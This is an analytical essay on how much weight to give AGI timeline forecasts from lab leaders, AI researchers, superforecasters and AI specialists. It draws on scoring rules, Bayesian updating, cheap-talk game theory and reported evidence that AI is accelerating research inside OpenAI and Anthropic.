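# How much to trust AI researchers, forecasters and lab leaders on when AGI will arrive

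## Who forecasts AGI and what makes a forecast credible

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or beats people at nearly all intellectual work. An AGI timeline is an estimate of when it will arrive, ideally given as probabilities by year. Company executives, academic researchers and professional forecasters publish timelines that differ by decades. Some expect AGI within a year or two, others around the middle of the century, and the president of OpenAI has suggested that it may already be here.

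*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, says that there are no experts outsiders can simply defer to on when AGI will arrive, and that the groups who forecast it have different weaknesses. That seems roughly right. An executive raising money for an AI company has a financial interest in the forecast, for example, while a geopolitical forecaster may never have trained a model.

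### The kinds of source

Insiders are the leaders and employees of companies that build frontier AI models. They see the next generation of models first, and 80,000 Hours counts company leaders among the people who have been most right about recent progress, though they have tended to be too optimistic. They also have products to sell, and people who doubt that AI will advance much rarely end up running AI labs.

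Published AI researchers are a much larger group, which surveyors reach by writing to people with recent papers. These researchers understand the technology, and fewer of them have staked their careers on AGI. But a person can publish for years on one type of algorithm without thinking hard about trends across the field, or about probabilities at all. The group also overlaps with the insiders, since company employees write papers too.

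Generalist forecasters are trusted because they have been accurate on many kinds of questions. The best known are superforecasters, who have top records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. These records are evidence of skill, but they cover events a few months or years away, and most superforecasters know less about AI than the people who build it.

Some forecasters specialise in AI. They know more about AI than the typical superforecaster and more about probability than the typical researcher, but many took up the subject because they already thought AI was a big deal. Samotsvety, a team of especially successful superforecasters, studied AI closely and in 2023 gave about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030. One of its leaders, Eli Lifland, now also forecasts for the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The AGI question on Metaculus, a public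 forecasting site, also seems to attract people with an unusual interest in AI. In February 2026 its forecasters averaged a 50% chance of AGI by 2033.

### Four dates and four definitions

The table below gives one forecast of each kind. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports the date that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave The Wall Street Journal. The researchers' figure comes from a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, as reported by 80,000 Hours. The superforecasters' median comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey, and appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The specialists' forecast comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026).

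| Source | When | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab leader: Hassabis | Reported 22 October 2026 | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years, so about 2028 or 2029 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI): unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2047 |
| Generalists: LEAP superforecasters | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | A commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of such tasks, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2047, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
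| AI specialists: AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The researchers' and superforecasters' medians are both 2047 by coincidence. The two groups answered three years apart, about different milestones, and the superforecasters' median assumes that AGI arrives this century. The researchers' figure is also old. LEAP offers a partial update, since its expert panel gave a median of 2050 in spring 2026, with a 25% chance by 2039. But that panel mixes AI scientists with industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, so the difference between 2047 and 2050 doesn't show a trend in what AI researchers think.

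How much of the disagreement is only about words? Less than one might hope. The AI Futures Project's milestone is in most respects harder to reach than LEAP's, because it involves beating the top experts and not just the 90th percentile. Its authors nonetheless give it something like even odds of arriving before 2028, about two decades ahead of the superforecasters' median. Putting both groups on LEAP's definition would probably widen the gap. (LEAP's limit on cost pulls the other way, but it would have to be a very expensive machine to account for twenty years.)

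In other cases, the definition of AGI matters a great deal. 80,000 Hours considers Metaculus's four conditions too strict because they include robotic abilities, and robotics lags behind the rest of AI. It also considers them too lax on long projects and original scientific insight. Hassabis has proposed the Einstein Test, in which a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 has to derive general relativity by itself. Many excellent professionals would fail this test. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave far later dates for the automation of all occupations than for the automation of all tasks.

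Some people who talk about timelines mean something other than AGI. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several other milestones they may have in mind, including when AI takes over AI research, when it first has large effects on the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Lifland and his co-authors mostly forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", which is roughly the point at which a company would rather give up all its human researchers than have the world's best human team and no AI. They expect to reach that point in 2027, but this is not a forecast that AGI will arrive that year.

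When a forecast was made also matters. The superforecasters answered in spring 2026. That autumn METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and Lifland and colleagues revised their dates within weeks. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest among them, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

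Hassabis has also shortened his forecast. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that in April he called AGI "very likely" within five years, in June he put it three to five years away, and in October two to three. Kanchwala warns that other outlets cite different earlier figures, so the exact sequence is in dispute. The dates implied by a phrase like "two to three years" also depend on when it was said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used the same window in January 2025, which pointed to 2027 or 2028, a year earlier than Hassabis's does now.

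### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

On ordinary questions, the standard way to judge whose probabilities deserve trust is to test forecasters for two separate abilities, calibration and discrimination. Well-calibrated forecasters give probabilities that match how often the events happen, so about 80% of the things they call 80% likely should occur. Discrimination is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

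Suppose three people forecast the same ten events, five of which happen. Ana gives every event a 50% chance, so her calibration is perfect, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which events to expect. Ben gives five events an 80% chance, and four of them happen. He gives the other five a 20% chance, and one happens. His calibration is also perfect, but his forecasts are useful because they separate likely events from unlikely ones, an ability called discrimination. Cleo sorts the events exactly as Ben does but gives them chances of 100% or 0%, so her discrimination equals his and her calibration is worse.

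The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures both abilities in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

- Ana is off by 0.5 every time, so she scores 0.25.
- Ben is off by 0.2 on eight events and by 0.8 on two: (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16.
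- Cleo is exactly right on eight events and as wrong as possible on two: 2 / 10 = 0.20.

The score also splits into parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on the events. When half of them happen, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is Ana's whole score. Ben's and Cleo's scores are each reduced by 0.09 for discrimination, because the events they thought likely happened 80% of the time and the others 20%, and both rates are 0.3 from the overall rate of 50% (0.3² = 0.09). Cleo's score then rises by 0.04 for calibration error, because her forecasts of 100% and 0% were each 0.2 from the actual rates (0.2² = 0.04).

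So Cleo still beats Ana, despite being overconfident. If she had sorted only seven of the ten events correctly, though, she would have scored 0.30, and Ana's forecast would have been better. Lab leaders may resemble Cleo and superforecasters may resemble Ana, but we can't tell without their scores on AGI, and there are none.

### Why nobody can score AGI dates yet

The most obvious obstacle to checking AGI forecasts is that one centred on 2047 has two decades to run. Even once AGI arrives, that single event can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because calibration is measured over many forecasts. If AGI came in 2027, someone who had given that year a 10% chance might be a poor forecaster, or might be a good one who had correctly judged the event unlikely.

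Deadlines that pass without AGI are weak evidence for the same reason. 80,000 Hours estimated that company leaders' statements in January 2025 implied a 25% chance of AGI by 2026. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0625 (lower is better), compared with 0.0025 for a forecast of 5%. Despite that gap, the miss would do little to discredit the 25% forecast, which gave a 75% chance that AGI wouldn't arrive.

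Many statements cannot be scored with the formula. Hassabis gave an estimate of two to three years but no probability. Lifland and colleagues do give probabilities, but their 2027 date for the superhuman researcher assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown of AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for such a slowdown. If companies carry one out, the 2027 forecast cannot be tested.

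AGI forecasts are also hard to score because there is no agreed rule for deciding whether AGI has arrived. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" in the same briefing, and concludes that the term has turned into marketing. Australian specialists rejected OpenAI's claim in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). A forecaster who had predicted AGI for 2026 could therefore claim to have been right, and a critic could dispute it. LEAP avoids this impasse by having its own panellists decide by majority whether AGI exists, which at least produces an answer.

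Trust therefore has to rest on indirect evidence, such as a source's record on nearer-term questions about AI. In spring 2026, the LEAP panellists forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed and with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Specialists have also misjudged progress. Lifland and colleagues read METR's autumn report as implying that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, but even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

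These misses were all underestimates of progress. But they concern only the next few months, and a person can be good at predicting that and bad at judging how far away AGI is. The other kind of indirect evidence is how a forecast was made.

### From the world to the headline

Every public forecast of AGI is the end of a chain:

the world → the evidence a source sees → the belief the source forms → the statement the source makes → the statements that reach the public

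Errors can enter at each step, and later steps can't restore information lost earlier. For example, a forecaster who is candid and well calibrated but has never seen inside a lab will carefully report a belief that rests on thin evidence.

Forecasters inside AI companies can see evidence that outsiders can't. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He could watch this happen at his own company, but most people couldn't, so they had to decide whether to believe him.

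Skill matters when forecasters turn evidence into beliefs, which is where people with the same evidence come to disagree. After METR's report, the AI Futures Project's forecasters all thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027. Mowshowitz, who had read the same report, put the chance somewhat under 50%.

Incentives and question wording can both make a stated forecast differ from what the forecaster believes. An executive may adjust a date to suit investors, and a survey respondent may give one date for "all tasks" and a much later one for "all occupations". Both can also shape the belief itself. A person who has spent ten years raising money on the promise of AGI may sincerely come to believe in the early date, and a researcher who has never thought about the question may form a belief only in response to its wording.

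Mowshowitz complains that forecasters should have updated months earlier, and asks whether they needed three people from METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. METR had looked inside the companies and had no model to sell, so its statement was stronger evidence than a similar one from the companies themselves. The likelihood ratio measures this difference by comparing how probable a statement is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. Still, Mowshowitz is partly right, because a forecaster who gives insiders' statements no weight ignores the earliest evidence available.

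Selection affects both who forecasts AGI and which forecasts get heard. People who already expect AGI soon are the most likely to join an AI company or spend their free time forecasting on Metaculus, and bold claims spread further than careful ones. When reporters pressed Brockman on whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, leaves out that qualification.

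## How much a forecaster's statement should change a listener's mind

Whether a forecaster has a motive for making a claim matters less than whether the forecaster would have made it anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, turns that thought into arithmetic:

odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The likelihood ratio is the chance of hearing the statement if the claim is true, divided by the chance of hearing it if the claim is false.

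Suppose a chief executive would say "AGI within three years" with probability 0.9 if AGI really is that close, and with probability 0.6 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. A listener who started at 20% multiplies odds of 0.25 by 1.5 and gets 0.375, which is a probability of about 27%. The inputs here are invented. (Nobody has measured how often executives announce AGI when it isn't coming.) But the result is quite sensitive to one of them:

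| Chance of the statement if AGI isn't that close | Likelihood ratio | Listener moves from 20% to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 43% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 69% |

A listener can completely dismiss a lab executive's statement with "they would say that anyway" only if the executive would be just as likely to make it if it were false. Otherwise the statement is still evidence, though it may be weak.

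Two listeners who agree on the ratio can also still disagree about AGI, because they may start from different probabilities. A ratio of 1.5 raises a 5% probability to about 7%, and a 50% probability to 60%. The ratio also applies only to a particular claim. If the executive uses a looser definition of AGI than the listener, the executive is likely to make the statement whether or not the listener's kind of AGI is close, and the ratio falls towards 1. Repetition adds little, because an executive who said "three years" in October will probably say it again in November whether or not AGI is close.

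### Statements against the speaker's interest

Suppose the same executive says instead that AGI is more than three years away. If the executive always makes one of these two statements, the chance of this one is 0.1 when AGI is close and 0.4 when it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The listener's odds fall from 0.25 to 0.0625, which means the probability falls from 20% to about 6%. This is a drop of 14 percentage points, compared with a rise of 7 after the optimistic statement.

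Pessimism moves the listener more because it was less expected, even if pessimists are no more honest than optimists. The listener expected to hear optimism with a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66, and pessimism with a probability of only 0.34. Weighted by these probabilities, the 7.3-point rise and the 14.1-point fall are equal (0.66 × 7.3 and 0.34 × 14.1 both come to about 4.8 points). They have to be equal, because a listener who could expect to end up higher on average should have started higher.

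Real executives can also say nothing. If doubters mostly keep quiet, open admissions that AGI is far off become rarer, and silence from someone who usually talks about AGI becomes mild evidence against an early date. Listeners also can't always tell which statement goes against the speaker's interest. An executive who fears regulation may want AGI to sound distant to legislators but close to investors.

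### Sincerity and accuracy

People who dismiss a lab leader's forecast often conflate the complaint that the leader doesn't believe it with the complaint that the leader believes it but is wrong. Either problem lowers the likelihood ratio, and a listener can't tell from the statement alone which one is present.

Suppose two executives, Dora and Emil, each say that AGI is within three years. Dora always says what she thinks, but she is an enthusiast who believes AGI is that close 90% of the time when it is and 60% of the time when it isn't. Emil has better judgment, since he believes it 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. But he is also a salesman, and he announces that AGI is close whenever he believes it and half the time when he doesn't. His chance of making the announcement is therefore 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 if AGI is close and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 if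 it isn't. Dora's chances are the same, so their statements deserve the same weight.

If the listener could read their minds, though, Emil's belief would be stronger evidence than Dora's. Learning that Emil really believes in the early date has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 and takes the listener from 20% to 50%. Learning that Dora really believes it leaves the listener at 27%, because her sincerity was never in doubt. Defenders of lab leaders may well be right that the leaders obviously mean what they say, but this makes the leaders' statements stronger evidence only if the leaders are like Emil.

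Interests can distort a belief without anyone lying, as the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in *Experts* (2001). He cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. We can't tell from these figures how many of the researchers were insincere, but I'd guess few were. Part of the gap might come from which drugs the companies chose to study.

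### What a biased speaker can convey

A statement is cheap talk if it carries no penalty for the speaker when it is false. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that cheap talk from a biased speaker can still be informative, but that it has to be coarse. In their model, the speaker knows something the listener doesn't, the listener acts on what the speaker says, and the two prefer somewhat different actions.

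Jiang (2025) works through the simplest version in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University. The true value, m, is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1. For AGI, 0 would mean very distant and 1 would mean imminent. The listener wants to choose an action y, such as how much to invest, that matches m. The speaker wants the listener to choose a higher action, m + b, where b is the speaker's bias. The listener's loss is (y − m)² and the speaker's is (y − m − b)².

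The speaker can't credibly report m exactly. If the listener believed exact reports, the speaker would add b to each one, and a listener who knew that would stop taking them at face value. But the speaker can still credibly say which of a few broad ranges m lies in, because claiming the next range up would move the listener further than the speaker wants.

To see how many ranges are possible, consider a speaker for whom m lies exactly on the border between two of them. This speaker must be indifferent between the two messages, or else the border would shift. The listener responds to each message with the midpoint of its range, and working through the algebra shows that each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b. With N ranges, these extra lengths add up to 4b × (1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) = 2N(N − 1)b. They have to fit on a scale of length 1 with some room left over, so N messages are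 possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

With a bias of 0.1, two messages give 0.4, which is within the limit, but three give 1.2, which exceeds it. The speaker can say "not soon", meaning anything from 0 to 0.3, or "soon", meaning anything from 0.3 to 1, and the listener responds with 0.15 or 0.65. The border is at 0.3 because a speaker there would like the listener to respond with 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. A bias of 0.01 would allow up to seven messages, and a bias of 0.05 up to three. At a bias of 0.25 or above, only one message is possible, so the listener learns nothing from it.

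Even with only two possible messages, the speaker in this example reduces the listener's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031, or by about 63%. "Soon" covers 70% of the scale and "not soon" only 30%, so a speaker biased toward "soon" conveys more by saying "not soon".

Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4*, from an MIT course, that every game of this kind also has an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information. If listeners ignore every message, speakers have no reason to choose their words carefully, and listeners are then right to ignore them. Treating all lab leaders' forecasts as hype could therefore, in principle, make those forecasts uninformative.

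### Where the model fits AGI forecasts

Lab leaders resemble the speaker in Crawford and Sobel's model in some ways. They know things that their audience doesn't, they lose little immediately if a date turns out wrong, and they tend to speak in broad windows like Hassabis's "two to three years". But a broad window doesn't prove that they are being strategically vague. The model's speaker knows the exact truth, whereas nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so an honest forecaster would be vague too.

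The model also generously assumes that the speaker wants the listener to be nearly right, off only by b. Wolitzky gives the contrasting case of a speaker who wants the listener to choose the same one of two actions whatever the truth is, so no message conveys any information. An executive who wants as much investment as possible, regardless of when AGI will arrive, is close to this case, but one who would suffer if investors built data centres ten years too early shares some of their interest in getting the date right.

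The biggest mismatch is that Crawford and Sobel's listener knows b, the size of the speaker's bias. People listening to lab leaders can guess the direction of the bias, at least for statements to investors, but not its size. The closest match is probably Morgan and Stocken's 2003 study of stock analysts, which Jiang summarises. In that study, investors can't tell which analysts share their interests, so analysts can convey bad news credibly but not good news. For an AI company's investors, the good news would be that AGI is coming soon.

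### Costly signals

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, to verifiable information, which a speaker can withhold but can't falsify. AGI dates are fairly close to the cheap-talk end. A leader who gets one wrong may lose some reputation, but usually years later, and with room to argue about what counts as AGI.

A costly signal is an action or statement that would be expensive for someone who didn't believe what it implies. Suppose a leader who believes in the early date would sign a contract that bankrupts the company if AGI is late with probability 0.5, and a leader who doesn't believe in it would sign with probability 0.05. The contract is strong evidence of belief, with a likelihood ratio of 10. It is much weaker evidence about AGI. If Emil signs, the ratio is

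(0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.41 / 0.14 ≈ 2.9

and a listener who started at 20% moves to 42%. If Dora signs, the ratio is only about 1.4 and the listener moves to 26%. Costly signals test sincerity, and they say something about AGI only to the extent that the person sending them has good judgment. The same limit applies to spending by AI companies, the most obvious costly signal in this debate.

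*Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) models the effect of penalties for false statements, such as legal penalties, when language is imprecise. In the model, a heavier penalty for literal untruth reduces exaggeration, but it also ties speakers to the literal meaning of their words, so their messages reflect more of the gap between that meaning and what listeners want to know. "AGI" is a very imprecise term, so a leader facing such a penalty could accurately forecast when AI will meet a lax definition of it and still tell listeners very little.

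### Known and unknown bias

If a leader always gives a date five years too early, a listener who knows this can add five years and lose no information. Bertomeu and Cheynel make the general point that a predictable bias can't deceive a rational listener, even though the statement is untrue. But if the same leader one day gives an honest date, listeners will add five years to that too, and the true statement will mislead them.

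Uncertainty about the bias is harder to deal with. Nguyen (2015), in *Reporting Bias*, presents a model by Fischer and Verrecchia in which investors read a manager's earnings report without knowing how much the manager wants to inflate the share price. They correct for the bias they expect. What they don't know about it acts like random noise in the report, so they give the report less weight:

weight = V / (V + E + B)

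V is the variance of the listener's own estimate, E is the variance of the speaker's honest error, and B is the variance of the bias, meaning how unsure the listener is about its size.

Suppose a listener thinks AGI is 20 years away, give or take 10 (a standard deviation, so V = 100). A leader's honest estimates have a standard deviation of 5 years (E = 25). The leader says "three years", and the listener expects the leader to have shaved off five, so the corrected report is eight years. Treating all the errors as bell-shaped and independent of each other, the listener should end up here:

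| What the listener knows about the bias | Weight on the corrected report | New estimate | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 5 years | 0.80 | 10.4 years | 4.5 years |
| It averages 5 years, give or take 5 | 0.67 | 12 years | 5.8 years |
| It averages 5 years, give or take 10 | 0.44 | 14.7 years | 7.5 years |

The average bias is five years in every row. Only the uncertainty about it changes, and that alone moves the final estimate by more than four years and leaves the listener much less sure of it. A large bias that everyone understands is less of a problem than a moderate one whose size nobody can estimate. I'd therefore rather hear from a forecaster who consistently exaggerates than from one whose motives I don't know.

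A listener can correct for a leader's exaggeration only if what the leader says still depends on their honest estimate. If a leader would say "three years" whether their honest estimate was five years or thirty, the statement doesn't help the listener tell which it was, and the likelihood ratio is 1.

In *How uncertain is the market about managers' reporting objectives?*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues fitted a version of the same model to share prices, earnings and corrected company accounts from 2003 onwards. They estimated that investors were generally only slightly uncertain about managers' incentives. They suggest that investors learn a lot from public filings about managers' pay and share trading. Investors can also see when a company has to restate its earnings. AGI forecasts have no equivalent of a restatement, so listeners are probably more uncertain about forecasters' bias, though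 nobody seems to have estimated this.

### Goldman's tests for choosing between experts

All of this assumes that the listener can put rough numbers on a speaker's judgment and bias. Goldman asks how a novice could do that when experts disagree and he can't assess the subject directly. He compares the novice to a juror who hears two contradictory eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out who was really at the scene and who has good eyesight. With AGI, access to unreleased models is a bit like being at the scene, and forecasting skill is a bit like eyesight.

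He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up on the problem, while accepting that novices have little hope of settling the experts' dispute themselves. Giving up seems too strong a response for AGI, where a listener can trust one source somewhat more than another without deciding which is right.

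Interests are the easiest to check, since anyone can find out who runs an AI company. Goldman thinks that, other things being equal, a novice should lean towards an expert who has no reason to slant the answer over one who does. He also warns that a whole research community can exaggerate its results to attract funding, and a novice would struggle to notice. Academic AI researchers also benefit when AI looks important, even though they don't sell AI products.

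Experts' arguments are harder to use for a novice, who usually can't judge the technical premises. But the novice may be able to see that one expert keeps answering the other's objections and gets no answers in return. Goldman treats this as a modest sign of greater expertise, and warns against mistaking quickness and polish for expertise. This comparison works best for forecasters who publish their reasoning at length, as the AI Futures Project does, since a date from an interview gives a novice almost nothing to compare.

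Credentials help less than usual, because no institution certifies people to predict when AGI will arrive. A doctorate in machine learning and a superforecaster's record are both relevant, but neither shows that someone has all the skills needed.

Counting experts isn't much better. Another expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert would be less likely to agree if the claim were false than if it were true, so people who repeat one another add none. Goldman argues that even without copying, a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. Experts are split on AGI in any case.

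Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130. Hardly anyone can judge it now, but anyone there on the day can check it by looking up. Predicted AGI dates can't yet be checked this way, but forecasts about the next year of AI progress soon can be. The most useful ones name a specific number, because repeatedly picking the right figure out of dozens takes much more luck than getting a yes-or-no question right.

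## What AI company insiders know that outsiders do not

Employees of an AI company can see the models it hasn't released, the results of its training runs, its research plans and the compute it has ordered. They can also see how much AI is speeding up their own work. METR had unusually good access to this material when it studied Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared, which includes benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of AI speed-up and forecasts of a future model's results.

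Few employees see all of this information. A chief executive presumably does, but someone in sales may know little about next year's training runs. Private information is therefore a better reason to trust a forecast from a company's head of research than to trust a survey of its whole staff.

### How far internal models lead released ones

Companies test and use their models before releasing them, and the dates are sometimes public. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the model's system card, so its staff already had GPT-4 when the company released ChatGPT with an older model that November. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) described experiments with Astra-class models that were under way by 20 July, and the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September.

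| Model | Inside the company by | Public release | Lead of at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, when training finished | March 2023 | Six months |
| o3 | 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced its test results | 16 April 2025 | Almost four months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 July 2026 | September 2026 | Six weeks |

These are minimum leads, because staff can watch a model's scores while it is still in training. Three cases are too few to show that the lead is shrinking. OpenAI published o3's scores months before it released the model, so outsiders knew roughly how good it was before they could use it.

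Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index of AI capability, and the best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a four-month lead amounts to nearly 5 points, about the gap between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models.

Sometimes the insiders' lead matters more. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from the company's graph that Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) scored about 153 and Mythos Preview (7 April) about 161. Anthropic had previously taken around six months to gain eight points. In March, an outsider extrapolating from released models would have guessed too low, while colleagues of the people testing Mythos would have known to expect a higher score.

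### What a lead is worth at different horizons

Suppose an insider sees AI progress six months before everyone else. The insider has then already seen half the period covered by a one-year forecast, but only 5% of the period covered by a ten-year forecast. The last column of this table is based on the assumption that progress varies at random around a known trend, so the typical error grows with the square root of the time still unseen.

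| Forecast horizon | Share of the period the insider has seen | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 29% |
| 3 years | 17% | 9% |
| 10 years | 5% | 3% |

Insiders should therefore be much better than outsiders at predicting next year's benchmark scores, slightly better at predictions two to three years out, like Hassabis's, and hardly better at predictions for 2036.

This arithmetic doesn't hold if the private information is about the pace of progress. Suppose AGI is forecast to be ten years away at the old pace. Learning that AI is already six months further along brings the forecast forward by six months, but learning that the pace has doubled brings it forward by five years. If the pace has doubled because AI is doing the research, it may well rise again. Whether AI companies are automating their own research is therefore probably the most valuable thing an insider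 could reveal to AGI forecasters.

Released models can hide a change in the pace of progress. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could have seen a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. That reading is much harder to defend when the internal models are included.

### How many research tasks OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, gives the most direct public figures on automation inside a lab. The figures cover agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. Among research tasks from staff that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March.

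The agents' success depended heavily on the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for users.

OpenAI had explained in September how it calculates such figures. An AI classifier reviews the sessions in which researchers hand work to agents, looks for evidence of how each task turned out, and estimates how long a person would have taken. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. In more than half of the successful tasks from the previous six months that would have taken a person four to eight hours, a researcher had to step in at least once.

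This method has the advantage of using real tasks that researchers wanted done, but its results depend on which tasks they choose to delegate. The success rate understates progress if researchers delegate harder work as the agents improve, and overstates it if they learn to avoid tasks the agents fail at. Tasks with a clear outcome may also be easier for agents than tasks without one.

Even if the 46% figure were perfectly accurate, it wouldn't mean that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. If it did, the remaining work would still limit the speedup. If agents did 46% of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would take 54% of the original time, so it would go 1 / 0.54 ≈ 1.9 times as fast. OpenAI similarly warns that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and that experiments also need compute.

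Usage has grown even faster than success. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day by the November report. Researchers evidently find the agents worth using. But OpenAI doesn't pay customer prices for its own models, and a lot of the use could be wasteful.

### The doubled pace at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a study in which METR measured the pace of progress at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

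The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI.

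A doubling may sound modest for a technology that is supposed to be automating research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why it isn't. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and didn't see the unredacted report. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI improves through more training compute and through better algorithms. If each used to supply half of the growth, and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms supplied two-thirds of it, 2.5 times is enough.
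2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour speeds up, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times for algorithms, which means four to nine times for labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so staying at the new pace requires still more labour. That brings Cotra to about ten times.

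Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models speed them up about twelvefold, which is surprisingly close to the tenfold figure. Cotra calls that figure very uncertain, and it is sensitive to small changes because the second step squares the speedup in algorithmic progress. If algorithms were improving only 1.5 times as fast, labour would need to speed up only 2.25 times.

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but limited compute for experiments could slow the process. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part of the argument that most affects the predicted date.

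### Why Anthropic's staff expect so much

In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. More than half of the staff think AI could handle at least 80% of their present job by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

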